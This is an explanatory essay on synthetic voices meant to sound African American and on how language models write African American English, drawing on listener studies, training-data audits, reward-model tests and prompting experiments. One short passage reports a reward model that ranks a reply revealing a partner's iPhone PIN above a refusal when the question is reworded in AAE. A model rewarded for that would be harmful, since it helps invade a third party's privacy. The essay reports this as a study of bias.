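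Apple put voices of this kind on many more devices in April 2021. Much like IBM, it recorded people and trained its neural TTS engine to imitate them, as described in *Apple Gives Siri Two New Voice Options*. Its public description was far vaguer than IBM's, promising only "more diverse Siri voices" (Apple, 2021). Nunoo (2021), in *Two new Siri voices in new Apple iPhone update may be African-American*, could report only a belief that the two new voices were Black. Pinhanez and colleagues, however, describe them as African American without qualification.

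Apple also stopped choosing a voice for users. AppleInsider's *Siri gets two new voices, user choice at setup in iOS 14.5* describes a menu of numbered American voices, with the two new ones between the two old ones. Everyone picks one when setting up the phone. Numbering the voices means Apple doesn't have to declare what a Black person sounds like, but users who want a Black voice must find it by ear. That takes a minute with four voices and would be impractical in a library of hundreds.

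### What the voice libraries offer now

Most companies today would rent a voice from such a library, and the libraries label Black voices inconsistently. In late 2026 the accent list on ElevenLabs' *Create Realistic African Accent Text to Speech* includes African, Jamaican, Cockney, New York, Texas and Southern USA, but not African American. The company's Japanese site has a page with "African American accent" in its title, but the text below describes African accents. This may be a translation mistake, but a buyer who trusted the title could get a Nigerian voice when they wanted an African American one.

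Labels can also disappear from one seller to another. Aria is an ElevenLabs voice that other companies resell. WaveSpeedAI's *ElevenLabs Voice ID List* describes her as a middle-aged woman with "an African-American accent", while Voximplant's *ElevenLabs* describes her only as American, expressive and suited to social media. Articulate, which makes software for online courses, has no Black label. In the forum thread *AI voice library search results and 'sort' function*, an employee lists eight accents, including Swedish and "Transatlantic".

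Narakeet sells 18 of its more than 900 voices under the label *African-American Text to Speech* and recommends them for tutoring, advertising and announcements in Black neighbourhoods. Its page is the easiest of its kind to find but one of the least informative, because Narakeet doesn't say who recorded the voices, where those people come from or whether any Black listener agreed with the label. The recommendations imply that the voices are authentic, but a buyer can't check this from the page.

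Even an accurate label can present Black speech as a departure from the norm. PRC-Saltillo's *Voices* includes samples labeled "U.S. English – Ella" and "U.S. English, African-American Adult Female – Tamira". Ella's label doesn't give her race or age. A fairer list would describe every voice in the same detail.

### Cloning and describing a voice

Companies that find nothing suitable in a library can clone a voice or generate one from a description. Cloning extends IBM's multi-speaker method. Developers train a model on recordings of a large number of people so that it learns how voices vary. The software then computes a numerical summary of a new speaker from a short recording and uses it in place of IBM's speaker label. The target speaker supplied 8 per cent of IBM's training audio, but when a voice is cloned from a one-minute clip, nearly everything the model has learnt about speech comes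 from other people.

A one-minute recording is long enough to capture the general quality of a voice, but it contains few examples of how the speaker stresses a question or ends a word before a vowel, so the model has to fill these gaps from its training. *It's Not a Representation of Me* (Gleason, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) used surveys and interviews to test the cloning services Speechify and ElevenLabs on five regional accents of English. As one would expect, clones from one-minute recordings often neutralised the speaker's accent, and others exaggerated it. Listeners also frequently rejected the accent labels on the services' ready-made voices. The study included African accents, such as Nigerian and Kenyan, but no African American ones. Its results are a good reason to test a clone of a Black American speaker, but they don't show how well the clone would do.

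ElevenLabs also makes "professional" clones from much longer recordings. The company's *Voice design* calls these its highest-quality voices. It recommends them for finished products over voices that customers create from a written description, whose quality varies with the prompt.

Generating a voice from a written description is nevertheless the easiest route, since it requires no speaker. Toback (2026), in *Creating Custom Voices With Elevenlabs*, tried it at Duke University. He wanted a narrator who sounded like an African American student from the Northeast, and he asked Google's Gemini to write the prompt. He had requested a "somewhat professional" voice, and Gemini's final version asked for "an articulate and intelligent tone", with energetic pacing, slight breathiness and "a touch of human grit". Only the words "African American" bear on whether the voice sounds Black, so ElevenLabs'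 model had to supply everything else the phrase implies. Toback had not asked for "articulate", which many Black Americans find condescending as a compliment. He thought the result was fantastic, but his account mentions no Black listeners.

One of ElevenLabs' own sample prompts shows the danger of leaving so much to the model, because it describes a stock character: a "very old, cranky and croaky African-American grandma".

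The method can still matter a great deal to someone who has had no better option. Weinberg, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, interviewed six people who speak through devices. One was a 36-year-old Black man whose device sounded to him like "a white man and a robot". He wrote a short prompt, "African-American man with a southern style voice". The researchers' software then asked him ten questions about his background and used his answers to write a longer prompt. He smiled when he heard the new voice, and chose it because it reminded him of his late stepfather.

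He said that in 31 years he had never heard a synthesizer that sounded like him. Acapela's Darius had been available in AssistiveWare's apps since 2022. Either he had not heard that voice or it did not sound like him, and both are possible when there is only one Black man's voice to choose from.

Another participant in the same study, who is white and Jewish and speaks Mandarin, had a worse experience. They asked for a voice that used Mandarin pronunciation for Chinese words but spoke English without a Chinese accent. The first voices still spoke English with a Chinese accent. Mentioning a group in a prompt can introduce a stereotype even when the writer has explicitly ruled it out.

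Voices that a supplier hosts can also change after a customer has approved them. Weinberg, the study's lead author, uses a device himself and spent a long time refining an Argentine voice on ElevenLabs. After the company updated its model, the voice began changing accent mid-sentence. Weinberg and colleagues recommend that suppliers keep old versions available and get users' consent before an update alters a voice. A company with a Black voice on such a service would need to test it with Black listeners again after every update, or arrange to keep the version those listeners approved.

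### One voice or several

IBM's participants asked how anyone could distil African American speech into one voice, and the project did not really answer them. It produced a professional woman's voice that they liked, but an older man from rural Georgia could fairly say that it does not represent him, however much the model improved. The voice's makers concede that even calling a synthetic voice "African American" is problematic because Black speech varies so much.

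Offering several voices would reduce the problem. Acapela's set includes men, women and children, but the voices aren't labelled by region. *1000 African Voices* (2024) presents a single system that speaks English in many African accents, a much wider range, though for a different population. IBM could have started a set with little extra casting, because its last focus group had four candidates at the top of the list.

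A company that wants a set of voices should also cast differently. IBM's groups looked for the best single candidate, which favours a voice that offends nobody. A panel choosing five could look for differences of age, region and formality, and could accept a strongly Southern voice that would never win on its own. The labels could then describe a person, such as a woman in her thirties from Atlanta, instead of offering a race as an accent. The roles need as much care as the accents. A larger set would only spread the stereotype if the white voices read the news and the Black ones were all laid-back friends or cranky grandmothers.

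A set of voices costs more than a single voice because each one needs its own studio time and listeners, but it might also ease the shortage of training data. If five Black actors each recorded as much as IBM's actor did, a shared model would have 27.5 hours of Black speech to train on. That is less than half of what IBM used from its four other speakers, and it is not known whether it would be enough to remove the faults IBM heard. A team could test this by training one actor's voice twice, once with the other four Black actors and once with IBM's four other speakers, and asking Black listeners to compare the results.

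## Testing whether listeners hear a synthetic voice as Black

Black listeners can tell a company which version of a voice sounds closest to the actor who recorded it, but their answers don't show whether people who know nothing about the project would think the speaker is Black. To find that out, the company has to play the voice to such people and ask who they think is talking. When IBM did this with its customer service voice, most listeners thought the speaker was white. How surprising that is depends on how accurately people can identify a speaker's race from a human voice.

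### Race and human voices

Thomas and Reaser (2004), in *Delimiting perceptual cues used for the ethnic labeling*, reviewed research on how well Americans can tell Black speakers from white ones by voice alone. Holliday (2023), in *Siri, you've changed! Acoustic properties and racialized judgments of voice assistants*, reports that the review covered 30 studies and that accuracy was generally above 75 per cent.

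The best-known experiments are in Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh's *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification* (1999). Baugh, a Black linguist who grew up in inner-city Philadelphia and Los Angeles, can speak AAE, Chicano English and Mainstream American English. He recorded a sentence about a flat to rent in each dialect, and 421 Stanford students heard his versions mixed with recordings of other people. The students had to identify each speaker as African American, Hispanic or European American, and as a man or a woman. The published scores range from 77 to 97 per cent correct, with 84 per cent for Baugh's AAE version.

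Fifty white students at the University of Delaware then heard only the word "hello" from Baugh's recordings, a clip of less than half a second. They named the right dialect 72 per cent of the time. Pinhanez and colleagues cite roughly that figure, but accuracy differed greatly between the dialects. The students recognised the mainstream "hello" 88 per cent of the time and the AAE one only 46 per cent. They mistook the AAE "hello" for mainstream English almost as often as they recognised it, in 842 of 2,000 trials.

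Other researchers have found the same lopsided errors. For *Asymmetric cultural effects on perceptual expertise underlie an own-race bias for voices* (2010), Perrachione, Chiao and Wong recorded 12 Black and 12 white men reading the same ten sentences. Ten Black and ten white listeners then judged each man's race. The listeners nearly always heard some of the Black men as Black, but usually heard others as white. They rarely heard a white man as Black. Black listeners were better at telling the two groups apart, but they also heard some of the Black men as white.

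How well listeners identify a speaker's race also depends on where the speaker comes from. In *Race Identification in American English*, Holt, Bent and colleagues (2024) played single words such as "heed" and "hid" to listeners in Indiana and North Carolina. All the speakers came from North Carolina, and in the west of the state Black speakers' vowels resemble those of their white neighbours. Listeners did only slightly better than chance with the western Black speakers. The paper's statistical model implies that Indiana listeners were right about 55 per cent of the time for Black men from the west and 82 per cent for those from the east. North Carolina listeners did slightly better overall. Holt and colleagues also caution that the "hello" results may not generalise, because one man produced all three dialects.

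Linguists have measured several cues that could produce these impressions. In Baugh's AAE "hello", the first vowel was further forward in the mouth, the first syllable lasted longer (115 milliseconds, compared with 90 in the mainstream version) and the voice contained slightly more noise. The point where the pitch peaked distinguished AAE only from Chicano English. None of these four cues explained why listeners so often mistook the AAE "hello" for mainstream English.

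Perrachione and colleagues analyzed whole sentences and found 50 places where a speaker might use an AAE pronunciation. The Black men whom listeners heard as Black used more of these pronunciations, such as dropping final consonants or turning "th" into a sound like "d" or "t". They also pronounced the vowel in "booth" further back in the mouth. The Black men whom listeners heard as white did not differ from the white men on any of these measures. Because the researchers made the measurements after the listening test, the results cannot prove that listeners relied on these cues.

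Listeners may rely less on melody than on vowels and consonants when judging whether a speaker is Black. Holliday reports that listeners in a study by Thomas and Reaser still did well when a computer flattened the speakers' pitch, but their accuracy fell close to chance when it filtered out the higher frequencies. Intonation probably matters too, because in Holliday's earlier experiment with filtered phrases, a rising pitch accent made listeners more likely to judge a speaker Black. Still, a synthetic voice that keeps an actor's melody but not her consonants could easily lose the most useful cues.

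### IBM's three studies

IBM's researchers made ten clips of their Black voice and, for comparison, ten of a voice they had built with the same technology from a white woman's recordings. Both voices spoke the same ten customer service lines in standard English.

The listeners were workers on Appen, a crowdsourcing site, who thought they were rating the realism of synthetic speech. In the direct-question study, each listener heard two clips of each voice. They rated the realism, chose the speaker's race from a list based on US census categories, and answered a question about the content to check that they had been listening.

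In the face-matching study, other workers thought they were helping to choose an avatar. They heard the same clips and picked the best match from six computer-generated faces of smiling women, two Black, two white and two East Asian. The instructions did not mention race.

| Study | Voice | Valid judgments | Black | White | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Black voice | 713 | 27% | 62% | 10% |
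| Direct question | White voice | 731 | 2% | 85% | 13% |
| Face matching | Black voice | 704 | 36% | 58% | 6% |
| Face matching | White voice | 700 | 4% | 91% | 5% |

In their discussion, Pinhanez and colleagues give starker figures of 74 per cent white to 15 per cent Black for the direct question, and 74 to 20 for the faces. These percentages combine judgments about both voices, so they make the Black voice seem harder to recognise than it was.

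Answers also varied widely between clips. When asked directly, 84 per cent of listeners called one clip Black, while only 11 per cent said so of another. White was the most common answer for eight of the ten clips and tied with Black on a ninth. Without the 84 per cent clip, the overall figure for the Black voice would fall from 27 to 22 per cent.

The two methods gave different results for which clips sounded Black. In the direct-question study, 84 per cent of listeners called one clip Black, but only 29 per cent of workers in the face-matching study matched it to a Black face. Only 15 per cent of listeners called another clip Black, but 94 per cent of workers matched it to a Black face. The choice of faces may explain the difference. Each clip seems to have had its own fixed set of six, and 84 of the 97 workers who heard the second clip chose the same Black woman, perhaps because they thought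 her age or expression suited the tone of the sentence. The direct question is a better test of perceived race, but even for that test, ten sentences are too few when the results vary this much between them.

IBM then held a focus group with ten African American employees from the panels that had chosen the actor. They heard three clips of the synthetic voice and three of the actor's recordings. All ten agreed that the voice was distinctively African American, and one said she knew "without a doubt" that it was a Black woman. Before hearing the crowd's results, they guessed that 70 to 90 per cent of listeners would have called it African American, with an average guess of 79 per cent.

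The researchers told the participants that the true figure was 18 per cent, lower than the 27 per cent in the published table. One participant was "absolutely baffled" and thought the voice was "too proper" for what most people imagine. Another thought the crowd expected Black people to use bad grammar. The participants said they themselves had listened for texture and intonation.

### Why most listeners answered "white"

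Pinhanez and colleagues favour the focus group's explanation that the general public expects a stereotype and did not hear one. But when they ask whether prejudice affected the results, they rightly answer only "possibly".

Standard grammar cannot be the whole reason, because the men in Perrachione's experiment all read the same standard sentences and listeners still heard many of them as unmistakably Black. A narrower, more plausible explanation is that listeners depend on AAE pronunciations and this voice had few of them. IBM wanted a professional voice with no regional accent, and some members of the casting panels had listened for full enunciation. Listeners who did not hear the voice as Black were not necessarily prejudiced, since Black listeners also heard some Black men as white.

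The percentages also combine how well listeners can tell the voices apart with how willing they are to answer "Black". Signal detection theory separates the two. It measures sensitivity as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the proportion of Black clips that listeners call Black and F is the proportion of white clips that they call Black. The function z converts each proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means that listeners cannot tell the voices apart.

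IBM's direct-question results, with H at 0.27 and F at 0.02, give a d′ of about 1.4. A listener with that sensitivity and no preference for either answer would get about 76 per cent of the clips right, which is close to the usual result for human voices. Perrachione's white and Black listeners averaged 1.9 and 2.3. IBM's figure is rough because it pools many people's answers about only two voices, but it suggests that listeners heard a difference between the voices and were very reluctant to call either one Black.

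Stereotypes could cause that reluctance, but so could the odds. Only about 12 per cent of American adults are Black, so a listener who is unsure about a voice will usually be right to guess "white". Perrachione and colleagues doubted that the odds fully explained the reluctance, because their Black listeners were even slower to answer "Black" than their white listeners were.

The synthetic voice may also have lost some of the actor's cues. IBM trained it on her recordings and on far more speech from four people who were not African American. Teleki and colleagues cite recent work that found people can easily tell synthetic copies of their own voices from recordings, and that the main differences are in accent and prosody. IBM never played the actor's own recordings to the listeners. If they had taken her for white as well, that would largely rule out the software as the cause.

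Poor data are a weaker explanation. In the direct-question study, IBM accepted only 300 of 941 workers and rejected nearly all the others because they looked like bots that submitted identical answers at the same moment. Some bots or inattentive people may still have been accepted and answered "white" every time. But if the genuine listeners had called the voice Black 80 per cent of the time, as the focus group expected, workers who never chose "Black" would have had to give about two-thirds of the accepted answers to bring the total down to 27 per cent. That seems unlikely, since those workers also had to answer a question about what the clip said.

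The largest gap is that IBM has no blind result for Black listeners, because it did not record the race of the workers in either crowd study. The focus group may well have been right about the actor's voice, but all ten members had been told that the company was making an African American voice and so expected to hear one. At least three of them must also have heard her audition.

### A blind experiment

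One experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would prepare the same 20 sentences in three versions: the actor's own recordings, the synthetic voice trained on her alone, and the synthetic voice trained on her and four other speakers. They would mix these with recordings of other Black and white people reading the same sentences, so that listeners could not guess which voice was being tested.

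Half of the listeners would be Black Americans. All the listeners would come from a panel that already holds their demographic details, and none would be connected to the company. As in IBM's study, they would think they were rating sound quality, and nobody would hear the same sentence twice.

| Explanation | Black listeners | Other listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders expect a stereotype | Recognise the actor and both synthetic voices | Miss all three |
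| Other speakers diluted the voice | Recognise the actor more often than the version trained with others | Show the same drop |
| The actor's speech has few cues | Often miss all three | Often miss all three |
| IBM's crowd data were poor | Recognise the voice IBM tested | Recognise it too |
| The focus group knew what to expect | Recognise the voice IBM tested much less than 100% of the time | No particular result |

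More than one explanation could be true. For example, the model might have weakened the actor's accent, and outsiders might have missed what remained. Testing the actor's recordings alongside both synthetic versions would show how much each problem contributed. If each person gave one answer for each version, about 170 listeners in each group would usually be enough to detect a gap between 60 and 45 per cent.

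Even if only outsiders failed to recognize the voice as Black, researchers would still have to find out why. Pinhanez and colleagues suggest asking listeners to concentrate on intonation or telling them that the speaker is educated. Researchers could tell a random half of the listeners that everyone in the recordings is a university graduate. If listeners had assumed the actor wasn't African American because she sounded educated, this hint should make them more likely to call her Black but no more likely to call the white speakers Black.

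### Siri's voices and their imagined owners

Holliday tested the four American Siri voices in April 2021, while the two new ones were still in beta and few people would have recognised them. She recruited 485 Americans through Prolific, of whom 70 per cent were white and 7 per cent Black. Each participant heard the four voices in random order, all reading the Rainbow Passage, a standard text in speech research. They chose a race, region and age group for each voice, and rated its friendliness, professionalism, funniness and competence on seven-point scales.

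Only 3 per cent of listeners heard Voice 1, the original man's voice, as Black, and only 1 per cent heard Voice 4, the original woman's voice, that way. Many more heard the new voices as Black, with 37 per cent for Voice 2, a woman's, and 42 per cent for Voice 3, a man's. Slightly more people still heard each new voice as white than as Black. As with IBM's voice, listeners clearly noticed a difference, but most did not identify the new voices as Black.

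Holliday found no significant effect of the listener's race, but only about 34 of the 485 listeners (7 per cent) were Black, too few to rule out a real difference. If the result held more widely, it would count against the idea that Black people readily hear what others miss.

Listeners heard only the synthetic voices, all reading the same passage, and generally rated all four well. But they rated Voice 3 the least competent, the least professional and the funniest. About a third placed the speaker in the Southeast, compared with fewer than 8 per cent for any other voice, and 37 per cent thought he was between 18 and 25. Holliday points out that together these answers match a stock character in American media, a young Black Southerner who is funny but not very capable.

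Listeners were nearly as likely to hear Voice 2 as Black, but they did not rate her lower in the same way. Listeners can therefore recognize a voice as Black without applying the whole stereotype to it. The study had only one new voice of each gender, so it cannot show what made the difference. The trait scores also combine all listeners' ratings of each voice, so they do not show whether the people who heard Voice 3 as Black were the ones who thought him incompetent.

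Holliday then measured 34 acoustic properties of the voices. Lower pitch and a property linked to breathiness were associated with being heard as Black. Voice 2 averaged 155 hertz, much lower than Voice 4's 210, but the two men's voices did not differ significantly in pitch. Four voices are too few to show which property influenced listeners. A developer who lowered the pitch of a man's voice to make it sound Black would be relying on a popular belief that, Holliday notes, measurements of real speakers do not necessarily support.

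Choosing Black listeners would not remove every bias from ratings like these. In a study of human and synthetic voices, Maltezou-Papastylianou et al. found that listeners of every ethnic group rated white speakers as more trustworthy than Black or South Asian ones. A company that asks a panel which voice sounds most trustworthy may therefore end up with a white voice, whatever the panel's ethnic makeup. Ross et al. (2026) complain that voice researchers tend to pay too little attention to who decides what sounds "pleasant" or "credible".

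### Recognition by whom?

Suppose a company generates 50 versions of a voice, plays them to crowd workers and keeps the one that most of them call Black. If the crowd resembled the US population, only about one worker in eight would be Black, so the company would be choosing the voice closest to a mostly non-Black group's idea of Black speech. That voice might resemble the character listeners imagined behind Voice 3 more than anyone the company's Black customers know.

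Participants in IBM's focus group saw this danger. One thought the voice already sounded Black and asked the developers not to add colloquialisms or change the enunciation "to try to make it sound Black". Another asked whether the aim was for African Americans to recognise the voice or for everyone else to. Pinhanez and colleagues conclude that, while present prejudices last, no technology could produce an ethical version that satisfies both audiences.

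That conclusion goes too far, because listeners of both races almost always recognised some of Perrachione's Black speakers as Black, even though they were reading standard sentences in their own accents. A company could probably find an actor who sounds Black to most Americans without performing a caricature. Black customers might not want that voice for customer service, however. IBM's panels preferred a more formal one, though other Black listeners might choose differently.

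The company therefore has to choose its audience before testing. If the voice is for Black users of a tutor or an assistant, the score that matters is how often they recognise it as Black without being told. One of IBM's participants asked of a voice that Black people recognise, "Do we care that anyone else doesn't?" A low score from the general public is no reason to change a voice meant for Black users.

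If the company also wants the public to know that it has a Black voice, it can say so in the voice menu or show a picture, either of which is safer than exaggerating the accent until strangers notice it. Pinhanez and colleagues suggest something similar, partly because one employee found that minority children responded quite differently once they could see who was talking.

People who speak through a device are a special case because strangers' guesses about them can affect their lives. Teleki and colleagues point out that a voice its user identifies with may mislead listeners about who is speaking, and that a voice listeners find neutral may not feel like the user's own. Baugh showed what can be at stake when he phoned landlords around San Francisco about advertised flats, using each of his three dialects at different times. In Woodside, where about 95 per cent of residents were white,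 he got appointments 70 per cent of the time in Mainstream American English and 29 per cent in AAE. In East Palo Alto, which had far more Black residents, he got them 58 per cent of the time in Mainstream American English and 79 per cent in AAE.

Someone who speaks through a device may want a voice that any listener would recognise as Black, or may prefer not to reveal to a landlord that they are Black. The device should offer several voices and let the user switch between them before a call.

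## Why language models write African American English too little or too much

Even a voice that Black customers recognise speaks words written by a language model. These models tend to slip into mainstream English unless they are asked for AAE, and then they often overdo it by combining markers that few speakers would use together.

An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, also used little African American English (AAE), even in reply to messages written in it. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, gave the model about 50 messages in AAE and looked for ten typical features of the dialect. They counted 63 instances in the messages and two in the replies. When the messages were in mainstream American English, the replies kept 78 per cent of that dialect's features.

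De Timmerman and colleagues found the same tendency when they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini to continue real conversations from CORAAL, with prompts that didn't mention dialect. Both models used less AAE than the speakers had. Gemini used the least with its reasoning mode on, even though that mode also made it the best at spotting AAE features in the transcripts.

A model's drift toward mainstream English is a fault when the user has switched AAE on or when the software is finishing the user's own sentence. In other cases it may not be, because a mainstream reply suits many users.

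### What the training text contains

A language model first learns from an enormous collection of text, mostly web pages, in a stage called pretraining. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 openly available collections for AAE, using software that estimates whose language a text most resembles. The software classed as AAE 0.007 per cent of the documents in RedPajama, 0.07 per cent in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and about 0.18 per cent in RedPajama-v2, which has had relatively little filtering.

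The software also made many mistakes. Three AAE speakers with training in linguistics checked a sample of the C4 texts it had picked out and found AAE features in fewer than half. Where the software's confidence was highest, they found them in only 23 per cent. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The software may also have missed AAE in pages written mostly in mainstream English, so the exact share of AAE is unknown, though clearly tiny.

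Developers reduce the share of African American English (AAE) in training data when they clean it. C4's makers dropped pages that contained any word on a block list. The counts in Deas and colleagues imply that this removed about 37 per cent of the pages classed as AAE, but only about 8 per cent of all pages. The missing copula was the most common AAE feature before this filtering and much less prominent after it. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on pages from RedPajama-v2, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE than mainstream English.

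Most of those filters were less likely to remove interview transcripts from CORAAL than tweets or song lyrics. The larger problem with ordinary AAE conversation is that so little of it is online.

The AAE that does get through is often performance. About 12 per cent of the AAE documents in C4 shared a run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with known hip hop lyrics, and the true share is probably higher because no database of lyrics is complete. Lyrics are real Black language, but few people speak that way in everyday tasks such as calling their bank.

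The annotators also thought that 51 per cent of the texts with AAE features probably did not come from a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a person. Others came from companies' social media accounts, such as "Ball out by clicking the link below", or from forum posts, such as "Dat be that real deal Hip Hop!" The forum post spells "that" as "dat" and uses "be" for something that does not happen repeatedly. A model trained on enough posts like it will learn both patterns.

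These findings help explain both failures. A model trained on very little AAE will usually assign a higher probability to a mainstream phrase. If someone asks for AAE by name, the model has to draw on whatever its training text associates with the dialect, and much of that is lyrics and imitation. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Deas and colleagues studied the text and not the models trained on it. They also could not examine the private training data behind commercial models such as GPT-4o.

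### What preference training adds

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further on human preferences. They collect people's choices between pairs of replies and use them to train a reward model, a program that scores replies. They then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher.

If a reward model gives AAE low scores, this stage pushes the language model away from it. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 openly available reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They used the original English and an AAE version produced by software that applied fixed rules for grammar and spelling. All 17 reward models picked the better reply less often in the AAE version, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

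When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, a reward model scored a refusal higher than a reply that supplied a number. Rewording the question as "What my partner iPhone PIN?" reversed the ranking.

All 17 also scored mainstream replies above the AAE versions of the same replies, even when the prompt was in AAE. The gaps after AAE prompts ranged from 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations, small to large by the usual conventions.

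The software's AAE was not very good, so low scores for it do not by themselves show that reward models penalise AAE. In one reply, for example, it had turned "upload" into "uploat". Mire and colleagues also tested 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. Nine reward models favoured AAE, six favoured mainstream English and two showed no clear preference. Those texts were mostly tweets, with no prompt to answer, so they do not closely resemble a chatbot's replies. The study gives good reason to suspect preference training, but it does not establish how severely reward models would mark down AAE that a speaker might actually write.

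De Timmerman and colleagues suspect that the training text and the reward models both contribute to the problem. They also suggest, but have not tested, that reasoning modes may write less AAE because developers train them mainly on mathematics, logic and code, which people write in standard English.

### The leaning in finished models

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (Wu, Emami and colleagues, 2026) measured the result in six finished models with 14 to 70 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Mistral Small 3.1, Phi-3, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers took 17,479 tweets in AAE, had Gemini 3 Flash translate them into mainstream English, and split each pair into a beginning and an ending. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, a model could continue with "Imma stay in my room" or "I'm going to stay in my room".

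All six models assigned higher probability to the mainstream endings, even when the sentence began in AAE. The difference was largest in sentences with multiple negation, such as "ain't nobody".

The models differed more when the researchers asked them to choose an ending outright. After an AAE beginning, Phi-4 chose the mainstream ending 60 per cent of the time, while Gemma 3 chose the AAE one 63 per cent of the time. But Phi-4's result reversed when they cut the sentences at the midpoint instead, and it chose the AAE ending 60 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute this to words that were missing or repeated where the mismatched ending joined the beginning, and they put more weight on the probabilities, which hardly changed.

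The probabilities are also an imperfect measure because they reflect spelling as well as dialect. One AAE ending reads "When Im On Hold for less Then 1 Minute it Would Hang Upp". Almost any model would assign a higher probability to the same sentence with standard spelling and capitalization, but the capitals and the extra "p" have nothing to do with AAE grammar. The models' bias against AAE may therefore be smaller than measured.

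Wu and colleagues then tried to correct the leaning by changing the models' internal calculations. They ran 7,000 pairs of sentences, each with an AAE and a mainstream version, through each model, recorded the numbers in its internal layers, and averaged the difference between the two versions. They then added that difference at four layers as the model ran, a method called activation steering. Steering raised the share of AAE endings the models chose by 18 to 24 percentage points, while fine-tuning, or further training on suitable examples, raised it by 6 to 12.

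Three AAE speakers from the research team also compared ordinary and steered continuations of 200 posts without knowing which was which. They flagged 35 per cent of the ordinary continuations as exaggerated, forced or stereotyped, and 5 per cent of the steered ones.

Steering the models towards AAE made them exaggerate it far less, which suggests that too little AAE and too much are not opposite ends of one scale. Both failures seem to stem from the models' poor ability to write as AAE speakers ordinarily do, which leaves them with mainstream sentences and a few conspicuous markers to add. A company can steer only a model that it runs itself, because steering requires access to the model's internal layers.

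### One sentence written well and badly

Suppose a transport assistant has to tell someone about a bus. The three versions below are the author's own illustration.

- Mainstream English: "Your bus is usually late on Fridays, but today it's on time."
- AAE, written well: "Your bus be late on Fridays, but today it's on time."
- AAE, written badly: "Yo, dat bus be late on Fridays, but today it be on time, no cap, fam."

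The good version changes very little. "Be" replaces "is usually" because the lateness recurs, and the second half keeps "it's" because it describes one bus on one day. The bad version has "be" in both halves, so it breaks the rule Green illustrated with the single baptismal pool. "No cap" and "fam" are slang, which would sound odd from a transport assistant in any dialect.

Spelling "that" as "dat" adds nothing to the meaning. Many Americans drop the "t" when they say "last bill", but hardly anyone writes "las' bill" when quoting a white newsreader. Respelling only the Black speaker's words makes an ordinary pronunciation look like a mistake.

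Many AAE speakers respell words online, so banning all unusual spellings would go too far. "Finna", which means "about to", is part of AAE grammar. But respelling by rule tends to sound false even when it follows real sound patterns. AAE-speaking linguistics students rated the spelling rules that Mire and colleagues used 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

Respelling is also unnecessary in a voice assistant because a voice built from a Black speaker's recordings already has that speaker's pronunciation. The TTS software may mispronounce a respelled word that is missing from its dictionary.

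### Asking for the dialect

Most companies rent a language model, so they control its dialect mainly through the prompt, the written instructions they send with each request.

The simplest prompt names the dialect in one line and needs no data. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, told Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 2 27B to write tweets in African American Vernacular English. The topics of the tweets were generally unobjectionable, but the models overused some grammatical features and underused others.

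The same researchers also told each model that it was an African American man or woman from a particular city, giving an interview about his or her life. They read ten of the stories from each model and found absent fathers, gangs, poverty, and escapes through basketball or the army. Some narrators also expressed pride in Black history or described mentoring young people, and many of the stories repeated the same phrases.

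An assistant with a persona would probably produce less of this sort of material when answering a question about a phone bill than a model does when writing a life story. A persona can also specify age, place and occasion, all of which affect how people speak AAE. But it makes the model portray a Black person when the company only wanted a way of talking, and the model fills in the rest of that person from stereotypes.

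A third approach is to tell the model to match the user's way of writing. The best-known evidence against it comes from older models. Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo to match the style and tone of messages in ten varieties of English, and native speakers of each variety rated the replies. For the eight non-standard varieties, ratings for stereotyping were about 10 per cent higher than for ordinary replies, and ratings for comprehension were 6 per cent lower. GPT-4's imitations were rated higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo's for comprehension, but also 14 per cent higher for stereotyping.

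Those averages cover Irish, Jamaican, Nigerian and other varieties as well as AAE, so they don't show how large the effect was for AAE alone. Both models are also long out of date, but the newer one imitated the varieties better and stereotyped more, so progress alone may not fix the problem. One AAE speaker in the study was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots reproducing the dialect at all.

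Putting real examples in the prompt has better support. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 104 Black Americans about seven kinds of AI tool, also tested how well models write the dialect. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral each received an instruction to write AAE, two to five real examples from CORAAL or Twitter, and the beginning of a real statement to finish. Black raters found the results about as authentic as the original statements.

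That is the most encouraging result for any of these prompts, but the examples may not fully explain it. Every prompt included examples, so there was no version without them for comparison. The models were also continuing a real person's words, which is easier than answering a question from scratch.

Wu and colleagues compared prompts with and without examples. An instruction to treat the two dialects as equal in meaning raised the choice of African American English (AAE) endings by 2 to 6 percentage points, and four worked examples raised it by 5 to 10. However, the instruction didn't ask for AAE, and the models chose between endings instead of writing their own.

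In the last method, the model answers in mainstream English and then translates the answer into AAE. Basoah and colleagues built an AAE assistant this way, with examples from CORAAL and Twitter in the translation prompt. The advantage is that a company can check the answer's facts and safety before translating it. This matters if reward models judge replies less accurately in AAE, as the iPhone PIN case suggests.

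But translating into AAE can require information that the mainstream sentence lacks. "The bus is late" could describe this morning or every morning, and AAE grammar distinguishes the two, so a system given only that sentence may choose the wrong meaning. Translation also adds a delay that people notice in spoken conversation. Even a careful translation may disappoint users, since the AAE speakers in that study trusted the mainstream assistant more.

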